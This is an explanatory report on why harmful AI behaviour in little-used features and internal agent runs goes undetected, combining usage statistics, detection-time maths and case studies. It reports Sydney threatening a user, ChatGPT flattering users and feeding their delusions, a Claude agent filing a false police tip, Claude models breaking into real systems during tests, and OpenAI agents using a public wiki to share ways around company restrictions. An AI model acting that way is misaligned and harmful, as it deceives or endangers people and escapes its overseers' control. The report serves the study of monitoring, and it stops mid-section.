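# Why harmful behavior in little-used AI features goes undetected for long periods

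## Low-traffic AI features and the delay before their failures are found

When a chatbot with millions of users starts giving harmful answers, the fault is often discovered within days, but the same fault in a feature with a few hundred users can last for months. This is mainly because most of the ways a company learns of a fault depend on people running into it, and at a given failure rate, fewer users means fewer encounters. It is harder to say how long the delay lasts, how much harm builds up in the meantime, and whether low use is to blame in a given case, since some very popular products have also done harm for months before anyone stopped it.

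A feature here means one deployed way to access an AI model, such as a chatbot persona, an assistant inside an app, a test in a single region, or a version in another language. Its traffic is the number of interactions it handles per day.

### One model behind many features

A company trains a large language model, the program that generates the text, and then uses that one model in many products, changing only what is built around it. Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that any user can configure and publish, show how little this can be. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes their three parts: instructions, including a system prompt (text that steers the model throughout the conversation); knowledge files that the creator uploads; and actions, which connect the model to web browsing, image generation or outside services. Creators could publish without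 any review. Of the 10,000 most popular custom GPTs, 7,706 were still reachable in February 2024. All of those had a system prompt, but only 34 percent had knowledge files and 2.6 percent used outside services. Most of them therefore differed from one another mainly in their written instructions.

Character.AI, a platform where users talk with invented or imitated personalities, works the same way. Users write a name, a description, a greeting and sometimes a longer definition, and the platform's model responds as that character. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the site, reports more than 10 million such characters.

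Who can find a fault depends on where it is. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that an alignment failure in a widely deployed model spreads to every agent built on it. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by sending email or moving money. Users of the largest product may well expose such a failure for everyone else. A mistake in one feature's instructions, files or tools stays in that feature, so only its own users can find it. Many faults involve both the model and the feature. In Stein's account, the model determines the tendency to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful action. A model that tends to invent facts can do more harm with access to a bank account than in a trivia game.

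Users also behave differently from one feature to another, even on the same model. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to the model's judgment on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat window and in Cowork, its agent for general work. Among conversations on Sonnet models alone, the gap was still 0.26. For conversations that produced a blog post, the median in chat or Cowork was 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. A person who goes through 13 rounds has more chances to catch something wrong than one who reads only the finished text.

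Failures can also go unnoticed because the firm that trained the model often does not run the feature and may know little about it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, cites earlier research finding that developers learn how others use their model only if the deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. The review also lists as a barrier that monitoring depends heavily on the use case. A check that works for one deployment may measure the wrong thing in another.

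A harmless fault in ChatGPT provides rare figures on how heavily a problem can be concentrated in one feature. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that training for the "Nerdy" option had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Goblins and gremlins began appearing in answers with GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, "Nerdy" produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. That makes the word roughly 78 times as frequent per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training also spread the habit to other modes.

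### From launch to fix

Detection latency is the time from the first harmful interaction until someone able to act recognizes the fault. It is only a part of the fault's life, which has six points worth dating:

1. **Launch.** The feature opens to users. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", so a limited regional test qualifies.
2. **First harmful interaction.** Somebody receives a harmful output, whether or not that person realizes it.
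3. **First outside sign.** A complaint, a forum post or a shared screenshot makes the problem visible beyond the conversation in which it occurred.
4. **Recognition by the company.** Someone with the power to change the feature understands that it has a fault. Detection latency normally ends here.
5. **Public knowledge.** A news report, a research paper or the company's own statement makes the fault known.
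6. **Fix.** The company corrects the feature or withdraws it.

These points do not always come in that order. A journalist may publish before anyone at the company has understood the problem, and internal monitoring may catch a fault that never becomes visible outside the company. Outsiders usually know only the dates of the launch, the publication and the fix. A reported delay of eight months may therefore mean that nobody noticed the problem for eight months, or that the company noticed it after one month and kept quiet for the other seven.

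Harmful behavior can stay out of public view for a long time because of three different failures. Sometimes no evidence of the harmful interactions reaches anyone who could recognize it. In other cases someone notices but nobody acts, because a complaint sits in a queue or staff see the pattern and think it minor. Sometimes the company knows and doesn't tell the public, which is mostly a problem of disclosure rather than detection. Better monitoring helps in the first case, but it does nothing about a complaint that employees have already read and set aside.

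ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" was mostly a problem that people noticed and left alone. Gizmodo reports that use of the word rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that OpenAI apparently did not find this very concerning at the time. By March 2026, with GPT-5.4 out, the references had increased further and some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation". A second internal analysis only then found the root of the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the personality that month. It was reasonable to give a verbal tic low priority, but the withdrawal date alone would suggest that the problem had gone unnoticed for months.

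At the other extreme, a company can recognize a failure, start repairing it and tell the public at nearly the same time. After updates made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged the problem in a public post. In the post, as quoted by Fortune, he promised some fixes that day and others within the week.

Low traffic most directly affects cases in which nobody noticed the harmful behavior. It can also prolong cases in which someone did notice, because a company may give low priority to fixing something that affects few people.

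### Four ways of finding out, and what to count

A fault can be found through four detection channels. In automated monitoring, software flags interactions that look harmful, sometimes with human reviewers behind it. User reports are complaints to the company or the platform. Outside discovery is the work of journalists, researchers and the curators of incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms. Examples include the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. In direct testing, the operator or an auditor sends the live feature synthetic probes, which are test interactions that come from no real user. Direct testing creates the interactions it needs, while monitoring, user reports and most outside discovery depend on the public using the feature.

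Traffic, λ, is the number of interactions a feature handles per day. The failure rate, p, is the probability that an interaction with a faulty feature is harmful, so the feature produces an average of λp harmful interactions a day. For example, a feature that handles 1,000 interactions a day and fails once in a thousand produces an average of one harmful interaction a day. The sampling rate, s, is the share of interactions that a person or automated system reviews. Recall, r, is the share of reviewed harmful interactions that the reviewer or classifier recognizes as harmful. A false alarm is a harmless interaction flagged as harmful. All of these affect how long detection takes, and traffic varies most between features.

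Harm before detection is the expected number of harmful interactions before someone recognizes the fault, weighted by severity if it varies. It can be lower for a fault with a longer detection latency. If two features each fail once in 1,000 interactions, and one handles 100,000 interactions a day, a fault found in 3 days causes about 300 harmful interactions. If the other handles 100 a day and its fault lasts 300 days, it causes about 30. The second fault takes a hundred times longer to find but does a tenth of the harm, unless each instance is much worse.

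### How use is spread

How much these delays matter depends on how many low-traffic features there are and how much use they get combined. The best counts come from marketplaces, where each listing shows a public usage figure.

Zhang and colleagues found that in stores for custom GPTs, the top 1 percent of apps drew 90 percent of daily interactions, and over 80 percent of apps had fewer than 100 conversations. *GPTZoo* (2024), a dataset from Hou, Zhao and colleagues, contains 414,720 custom GPTs with no chats and 24 with more than 5 million each.

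Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected 3.02 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. The median character had 373 chats, and the most popular had 457 million. About 48,000 characters, 1.6 percent of the sample, accounted for over 80 percent of all interactions. These counts start from each character's creation, so a year-old character at the median would have averaged about one chat a day.

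The exact percentages may be off because of how Lee and Joseph chose their sample. They started from creators featured on the site's front page and followed links from user to user, which probably favors better-connected creators and raises the median. They also took at most five random characters from each creator, though the most followed creators had each made between 100 and 700, so the sample misses some of the most popular characters. Neither bias is nearly large enough to explain the million-to-one gap between the most popular character and the median.

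Tools for AI agents show a milder version of the pattern. Stein tracked 177,436 of them and found that software development accounted for 67 percent of published tools and 90 percent of downloads. Every other kind of work, finance and administration included, made up a third of the tools and a tenth of the downloads. (A download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool.)

The number of small features can also grow very fast. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, cites counts for one marketplace of 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. The study excluded the most popular listings, on the ground that they were already under scrutiny, and the unused ones, because "a skill nobody installs exposes nobody". Large totals can therefore overstate the danger, since the 414,720 custom GPTs without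 a single chat have harmed no one. The features that matter here have some users, but too few to make a fault easy to notice.

### What companies publish

Much less is known about the large companies' own products, because the companies mostly publish use by topic or country and seldom by feature. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of a representative sample of conversations. By July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the total message volume. These figures don't show how many people use a given personality, integration or regional test.

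Newer editions add similar detail. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October with figures up to September, breaks use down by topic, country, age and subscription plan, but leaves out business accounts, the programming product Codex, and countries with insufficient data. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) compares the rankings of 144 countries by messages per person, but has usable estimates of image and other multimedia use for only 126. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly write in a language other than English now make up over half of active users, but charts growth only for languages with at least a million active users. Such cutoffs are sensible for privacy and statistical reliability, but they also exclude the smallest groups of users, where the fewest people would encounter a local fault.

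Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern. The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index names the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the leading users of Claude.ai, and describes worldwide use as persistently uneven, which Anthropic relates to income per person. The Decoder reported that an edition based on February data found the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24 percent three months earlier. Activity is spreading across more kinds of task, but tasks are not the same as features. The June edition comes closest to a breakdown by feature, separating chat and Cowork from Claude Code and from the API that other firms' software uses to reach the model, but each of these categories is enormous.

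How much traffic a language gets depends more on the product than on the language. English-language characters account for 87 percent of interactions in Lee and Joseph's sample. Apart from English, only Russian, Spanish and Portuguese exceed 1 percent of characters or interactions, so Polish and Thai each make up very little of that platform's use. On ChatGPT, the smallest language on OpenAI's chart has a million active users.

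OpenAI published the 2.5 percent share for "Nerdy" only because it was explaining a fault. The figure is useful but can mislead, because 2.5 percent of ChatGPT is not low traffic. At the 2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, it would come to about 60 million. Users and reviewers find a fault by encountering instances of it, so the absolute count matters far more than the share of the parent product. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 60 times a day.

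### An illustration with 1,000 features

No company publishes the full distribution, so this example uses an invented one. In it, 1,000 features share 1 million interactions a day in proportion to 1/rank, so the second feature gets half as much use as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.485, so the feature at rank k receives about 1/(7.485 × k) of the total.

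| Features, by rank | Share of interactions | Interactions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1st alone | 13% | about 134,000 |
| 1st to 10th together | 39% | about 391,000 |
| 11th to 100th together | 30% | about 302,000 |
| 101st to 1,000th together | 31% | about 307,000 |
| 1,000th alone | 0.013% | about 134 |

The 900 least-used features together handle more than twice the traffic of the most-used one. If each feature has its own fault, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the most-used feature produces about 13 harmful interactions a day, all of the same kind. The 900 least-used features together produce about 31 a day, but each produces at most about one a week, and the least-used of all produces one every 75 days. A company that reviewed only its ten largest features would cover 39 percent of interactions and miss every fault confined to the other 990.

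Use is more concentrated in real marketplaces than this rule predicts. Applied to 3.02 million characters, the rule would give the top 1.6 percent about 73 percent of all use, but Lee and Joseph measured 80-odd percent. The gap is wider in the custom GPT stores, where the bottom 99 percent of apps share only a tenth of daily interactions. Monitoring the most popular 1 percent therefore covers most use, and the small features account for less of the total than the illustration suggests. They can still matter a great deal if a failure in one of them is unusually serious, and even a feature with a restricted audience can be high-stakes. One of the tools that Stein classes as high-stakes lets agents execute financial trades and has users mainly in Cyprus.

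## Documented failures and how long each went unnoticed

Dated evidence traces two failures in little-used public features most of the way from launch to fix. One involved Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft tested in India, and the other a group of AI-run profiles on Instagram and Facebook. Three more cases date from 2026 and involve AI agents that a company was training, testing or otherwise running internally, with no public users who could complain. Two failures in ChatGPT test whether traffic alone determines how quickly a failure is noticed. If it did, both should have come to light within days.

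### Sydney in India

Sydney was the code name of a chat feature in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that the company began testing it in India in late 2020, using earlier models. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023), citing The Verge, reports public tests in a few countries from 2021. In its statements to the press, Microsoft did not say how many people used the feature.

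On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about the chatbot Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that Sydney had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, its reply included "You cannot report me to anyone" and "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the transcript was authentic, but it resembled what many people saw from Bing three months later.

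Other users added their own stories to the thread. Futurism describes one from 5 December, in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When a user named Elon Musk as the owner, it accused the user of spreading disinformation. According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered said she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing.

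By then a user had posted a complaint with a transcript on Microsoft's website, and someone working for the company had read it. She apparently didn't know the feature existed. That would be very unlikely with a flagship product, and it suggests that low use can delay recognition even after a user has properly reported the problem.

Microsoft launched a preview of the new Bing in early February 2023, with testers in more than 169 countries. Disturbing conversations began to circulate within days. In the best known, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. On 20 February, 89 days after Gupta's post, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping firm Nomic, posted on Mastodon about the Indian forum thread. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, linked to the thread the same day. The AI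 critic Gary Marcus wrote about it the next day, admitting he had first suspected a hoax.

It is less clear when Microsoft recognized the problem. On 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Roulston, however, said that lessons from the test had "helped to inform our work with the new Bing preview". A Bloomberg report carried by The Star said that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses that dated back to November.

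If Bloomberg was right, some staff were working on the behavior while a senior executive believed that nobody had complained of it, which is quite possible in a large company. But the spokesperson in the same report said only that Microsoft continued "to tune our techniques", without mentioning aggression, and the company did not comment when Mollman asked about Gupta's exchange. The evidence that Microsoft had recognized this fault before the launch is therefore thin, though it is enough to make "undetected for three months" too strong. The complaint went 89 days without public attention, at least one responsible executive missed it, and any repair in the meantime did not prevent similar behavior after the launch.

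The 89 days also start from the first known complaint. The test had been running in some form for about two years by then, and no one knows how many earlier users received an abusive answer and left without reporting it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behavior would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but the Indian test had put the chatbot in front of real users, and some of them had reported this behavior.

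By 21 February, soon after the launch, the company had limited how many interactions a user could have with Bing. Jordi Ribas, the executive responsible for search, had also explained publicly that very long sessions could confuse the model.

### Meta's AI-run profiles

In September 2023 Meta opened a set of Instagram and Facebook accounts labeled "AI managed by Meta". Each had an invented personality, a biography and AI-generated posts, and users could chat with it. Engadget's *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong* lists a retired textile businessman called Grandpa Brian, a dating coach called Carter, and Liv, whose profile introduced her as a "proud Black queer momma of 2".

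According to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*, users almost universally ignored the accounts. Meta deleted many of them. The rest posted nothing after April 2024, but Meta kept their chatbots running for about nine more months.

Meta's old AI characters came to public attention because people mistook them for new ones. Around the New Year of 2025, the Financial Times published an interview with Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president, who expected AI characters to exist on the company's platforms much as ordinary accounts do. People went looking for these characters and found the old ones. Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, asked one of them, Liv, about its makers and posted the answers, which described a mostly white team with no Black members. Another journalist, Mady Castigan, got Liv to say that its creators had drawn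 on a television character, played by Sofia Vergara, who is neither Black nor queer. A chatbot is a poor source on who built it, and these answers may well have been invented, but Meta's product was still giving them to the public.

Users then discovered that they could not block the accounts. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* adds that they could not restrict or report them either. Meta confirmed that a bug affected blocking and said it was removing the accounts to fix it. The profiles of Liv and 27 other characters disappeared on 3 January 2025, roughly 15 months after the launch but only about a week after the interview.

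Those 15 months are an upper limit on how long the problems went undetected, because no public record shows when Liv first gave such an answer or when the bug first appeared. Some of what people objected to was never hidden. Liv's biography was already public in September 2023, and Meta knew what it had written there, but too few people had seen it to criticize that decision. The chat answers and the blocking bug were faults, and the lack of visitors is a convincing explanation for why they went unnoticed. If users could not report the accounts, the few who found a problem also lacked the most obvious way to tell Meta.

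The lack of visitors also kept the damage small. Most of the offense came in the final week, when the profiles suddenly had an audience.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the first agent case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a single form there, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders.

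Anthropic told the police about this on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They searched the website's records and found the tip listed as spam, with no sign that anyone had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic published its own account two days later and also described a case in which a model had submitted forms to another government website.

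The police had been unaware of the tip for 81 days. The news reports do not give the date when Anthropic's staff recognized what the model had done, so it is unclear how much of that time was detection latency. Some of it may have gone into investigating the incident and notifying other agencies. The reports do explain why the police noticed nothing. The tip was labeled as spam, so no detective spent time on it. This prevented most of the harm, but it also removed the only evidence that might have led someone in Philadelphia to ask where the message came from. Because the incident involved one form on one day, no further tips arrived to suggest a pattern.

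### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

DseWiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. In the spring of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on timed web-research tasks began using it as a message board, leaving one another answers and advice on getting around the company's restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

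News reports disagree about how long the edits went unnoticed. Someone had already noticed them before two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across them in late August while searching the web for traces of AI agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) nevertheless describes the edits as "undetected until late August".

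Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarizes the timeline that the researchers reconstructed. The agents first posted on DseWiki on 24 May. Nine days later, on 2 June, a human moderator saw the posts and started cleaning up. The site normally got two edits a year, so a burst of activity was easy to spot. The moderator could delete pages but had no control over the agents, and the edits continued. On 16 June they increased sharply, to about 13,000 over the following week.

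IP addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared in the site's logs on 21 June, and the browsing looked human. The editing stopped the next day, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. If so, someone able to act had recognized the problem by 21 June, 28 days after the first post on the site and five days after the sharp increase.

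Reuters, as Willison quotes it, reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". This is compatible with the 21 June date, which was almost eleven weeks before the article, and senior officials may also have heard later than the employees who visited the site. OpenAI has not clarified when it learned of the edits, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the company's public statement left this out.

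The researchers' report and the Reuters story appeared on the same day, 103 days after the first post. If OpenAI did know by 21 June, about three quarters of that period was a delay in disclosure. The company later explained that it had historically treated misalignment, a model's failure to follow human intentions, mostly as a research question to be written up in research publications. Reuters' sources said instead that OpenAI kept quiet while it dealt with its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. On 16 September it published a disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six other cases of unexpected or concerning behavior.

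The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argues that automated monitoring failed completely here. It did fail to prevent thousands of posts, but we don't know what led OpenAI's employees to the wiki in June, and it may have been an internal alert. The 28-day figure may also be too low. Agents had made test edits on another wiki as early as 11 May, and Byrd told Fortune (2026) that further findings pointed to activity before and after the period his group had first described.

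### Anthropic's January evaluation

The break-in at Hugging Face also led to the discovery of the oldest of the three agent cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations, starting in April. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Anthropic was able to contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

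The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it had an AI agent search them, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, undiscovered for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026.

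Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many evaluations unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9 percent, and Claude reviewed all of them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

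Finding all four known incidents is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small sample, and the people who designed the scan already knew what those incidents looked like. An incident that left no recognizable network address would not have reached the second stage. Anthropic's earlier experience also shows that a search can seem complete but omit a relevant group of records.

The incidents were rare as well as unexpected. The three from the first review involved six test runs, or about one in every 23,500 transcripts that Anthropic examined. The company had held evidence of the fourth in its own files since January, so finding it didn't require a complaint. It seems nobody had a strong enough reason to look until another company had a similar accident.

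In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets they believed were simulated. After a longer analysis of the first three, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased toward believing the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic therefore recognized the configuration problem in July, but the problem with the models only later.

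### Two failures in ChatGPT

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to restore the previous version.

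People inside OpenAI recognized the problem with the new version of ChatGPT before the public complained. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the version before its release and found that it felt off, too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going. But in trials with a portion of users, people preferred it and came back more often, and OpenAI released it based on those results. The quick public reaction makes this look like a case of heavy traffic exposing a fault, but the complaints mainly made a known problem too embarrassing to ignore.

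The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hundreds of millions of people had therefore been using a noticeably flattering chatbot for about a month without a comparable outcry, and they kept using it after the rollback.

In the other failure, people lost touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 mental health crises during such conversations. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot had assured a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation.

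An early sign came in March 2025, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages and asked colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said this put the behavior "on our radar". The company still did not see how common such conversations were. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress.

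OpenAI had reason to expect something like this. In 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, OpenAI employees debated whether emotionally vulnerable people would come to depend on chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She said some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study with 981 participants, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

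In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI's safety team analyzed a statistical sample of conversations only after that release, at least five months after the emails. The team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people.

The 560,000 includes people who would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. The rate may also have been different in the spring, because the team took the sample after the switch to a safer model. But at the measured rate, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about seven people with these signs. OpenAI had plenty of traffic to sample and could have learned months earlier that the March emails were not isolated cases, but it had not yet decided to look.

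### Comparing the delays

The table gives the date of each step in each case, as precisely as the sources allow. The label "Agents" marks the three cases that did not involve a public feature.

| Case | Harm began | First sign outside the company | Company recognized it | Public learned of it | Fix or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney test in India | Unknown; test began late 2020 | 23 Nov 2022 | Disputed; by late Feb 2023 | 20 Feb 2023 | Limit on chats by 21 Feb 2023, after launch of new Bing |
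| Meta's AI profiles | Unknown; launch in Sept 2023 | Around New Year 2025 | By 3 Jan 2025 | Around New Year 2025 | 3 Jan 2025 |
| False police tip (agents) | 18 July 2026 | None noticed | By 7 Oct 2026 | 9 Oct 2026 | Changes to training announced 9 Oct 2026 |
| German wiki (agents) | 24 May 2026 or earlier | 2 June 2026 | Probably by 21 June 2026 | 4 Sept 2026 | 22 June 2026, with a brief return on 1–2 July |
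| Anthropic evaluation (agents) | Jan 2026 | None known | Aug 2026 | After Aug 2026 | Halt to evaluations with possible internet access by 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | One team before release | 25–27 April 2025 | Decision to withdraw on 27 April 2025 |
| Delusions in ChatGPT | By March 2025 | March 2025 | March 2025; scale after Aug 2025 | By Aug 2025 | Partial, from Aug 2025 |

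Sydney's Indian test and the launch of the new Bing are the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison. The same company ran chatbots with a very similar fault, first in a little-known test and then in a widely publicized launch. The complaint about the test went 89 days without public attention, while the launched version was on the front page of the New York Times within about two weeks. But the models had also changed, ChatGPT had made chatbots a major news subject, and the February testers included journalists with large audiences. The comparison fits the idea that low use delays discovery, but it can't show how much of the difference was due to use.

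The two ChatGPT failures allow the opposite comparison, because traffic was about the same but the kind of fault differed. The absurd praise brought down an update in two days, while the delusions took at least five months to measure. Absurd praise for a cereal café is obvious from a single answer and easy to share as a joke. A delusion can build up over weeks in one person's private conversations, and that person may believe that everything is going very well. The people who wrote to Altman in March were enthusiastic. Heavy traffic produces more of these conversations, but it does not help much with detection if the people having them see nothing wrong and no one else is looking.

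As in the earlier worked example, a problem that goes unnoticed for longer can cause less harm. Meta's profiles may have had their faults for 15 months, three times as long as OpenAI took to measure the delusions. The ChatGPT case involved deaths, while Meta's profiles led to a week of ridicule and justified offense.

The failures in little-used features and agents often came to public attention because of an event elsewhere. The launch of Bing's chatbot sent people to the Sydney thread, and an interview about future products sent them to Meta's old profiles. The Hugging Face break-in prompted both Anthropic's review and the outside search that uncovered the German wiki. The date of public discovery in these four cases therefore depended heavily on something other than the fault itself. If Microsoft had canceled Bing's chatbot in January 2023, Gupta's complaint might have stayed unread until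 the company took the forum down. The length of such a delay is partly accidental, so it would be a mistake to treat 89 days or 15 months as typical.

These seven cases cannot establish a typical delay. Only two involve little-used features that the public could reach, and all seven were eventually found, so the sample leaves out every fault that is still hidden. The cases do show that harm in a very popular product can take more than days to come to light, as the delusions did, and that a detailed complaint can appear on a company's own website without reaching an executive responsible for the product, as happened with Sydney.

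No one can tell from these cases whether low traffic usually causes long delays, because the most important number, how much each feature was used, is missing. Without knowing how many conversations Sydney had in India or how many people ever wrote to Liv, we can't say whether their faults stayed hidden longer than expected for features of that size.

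## How traffic, failure rate and sampling set the time to detection

A feature's expected time to detection depends on its traffic λ, its failure rate p, the sampling rate s and the reviewers' recall r. The basic calculation assumes that failures occur independently, that reviewers choose what to read at random, and that a reviewer who recognizes a fault can get someone to act on it.

### From interactions to a waiting time

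A faulty feature produces λp harmful interactions each day, and reviewers recognize λpsr of them. Statisticians call keeping only some events from a random stream "thinning." Random's *Thinning and Superposition*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, gives the example of a counter that registers some radioactive emissions and misses others. If the emissions follow a Poisson process, the registered ones do too, at a proportionally lower rate.

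In a Poisson process, events arrive at a constant average rate, and the number in one period doesn't affect the number in the next. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* defines it as a process in which the gaps between events are independent and follow an exponential distribution. The average gap is one divided by the rate, so the average wait for the first recognized failure is 1/(λpsr) days.

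Suppose two features have the same fault, which makes 1 interaction in 10,000 harmful. Reviewers read 1 percent of each feature's interactions and recognize half of the harmful ones they read.

| | Large feature | Small feature |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions per day | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful interactions per day | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Interactions reviewed per day | 100,000 | 10 |
| Harmful interactions recognized per day | 5 | 0.0005 |
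| Average wait for the first | 4.8 hours | 2,000 days |

The small feature has a ten-thousandth of the traffic and waits ten thousand times as long, about five and a half years. (This counts from the moment the fault appears. Detection latency starts with the first harmful interaction, which takes 10 days on average to occur in the small feature, so it averages 1,990 days.)

Individual waits vary a lot around the average. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the agency's engineering handbook, gives the median as 0.693 times the mean, so half of such faults in small features would be found within about 1,390 days. About 17 percent would be found in the first year, and 5 percent would go undetected for more than 16 years. Finding a fault quickly in a small feature may therefore reflect luck more than good monitoring.

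The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so if the small feature has the fault, the expected remaining wait is still 2,000 days after 1,000 days without a recognized failure.

A company may not act on a single example, especially if it looks like a fluke. The average wait for the k-th recognized failure is k times the average wait for the first, so managers who want three examples will wait an average of about 14 hours for the large feature and 6,000 days for the small one. The wait for three is more predictable relative to its length. By the formulas in Random's *The Gamma Distribution*, its standard deviation is 58 percent of its mean, compared with 100 percent for a single failure.

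### The same harm in both features

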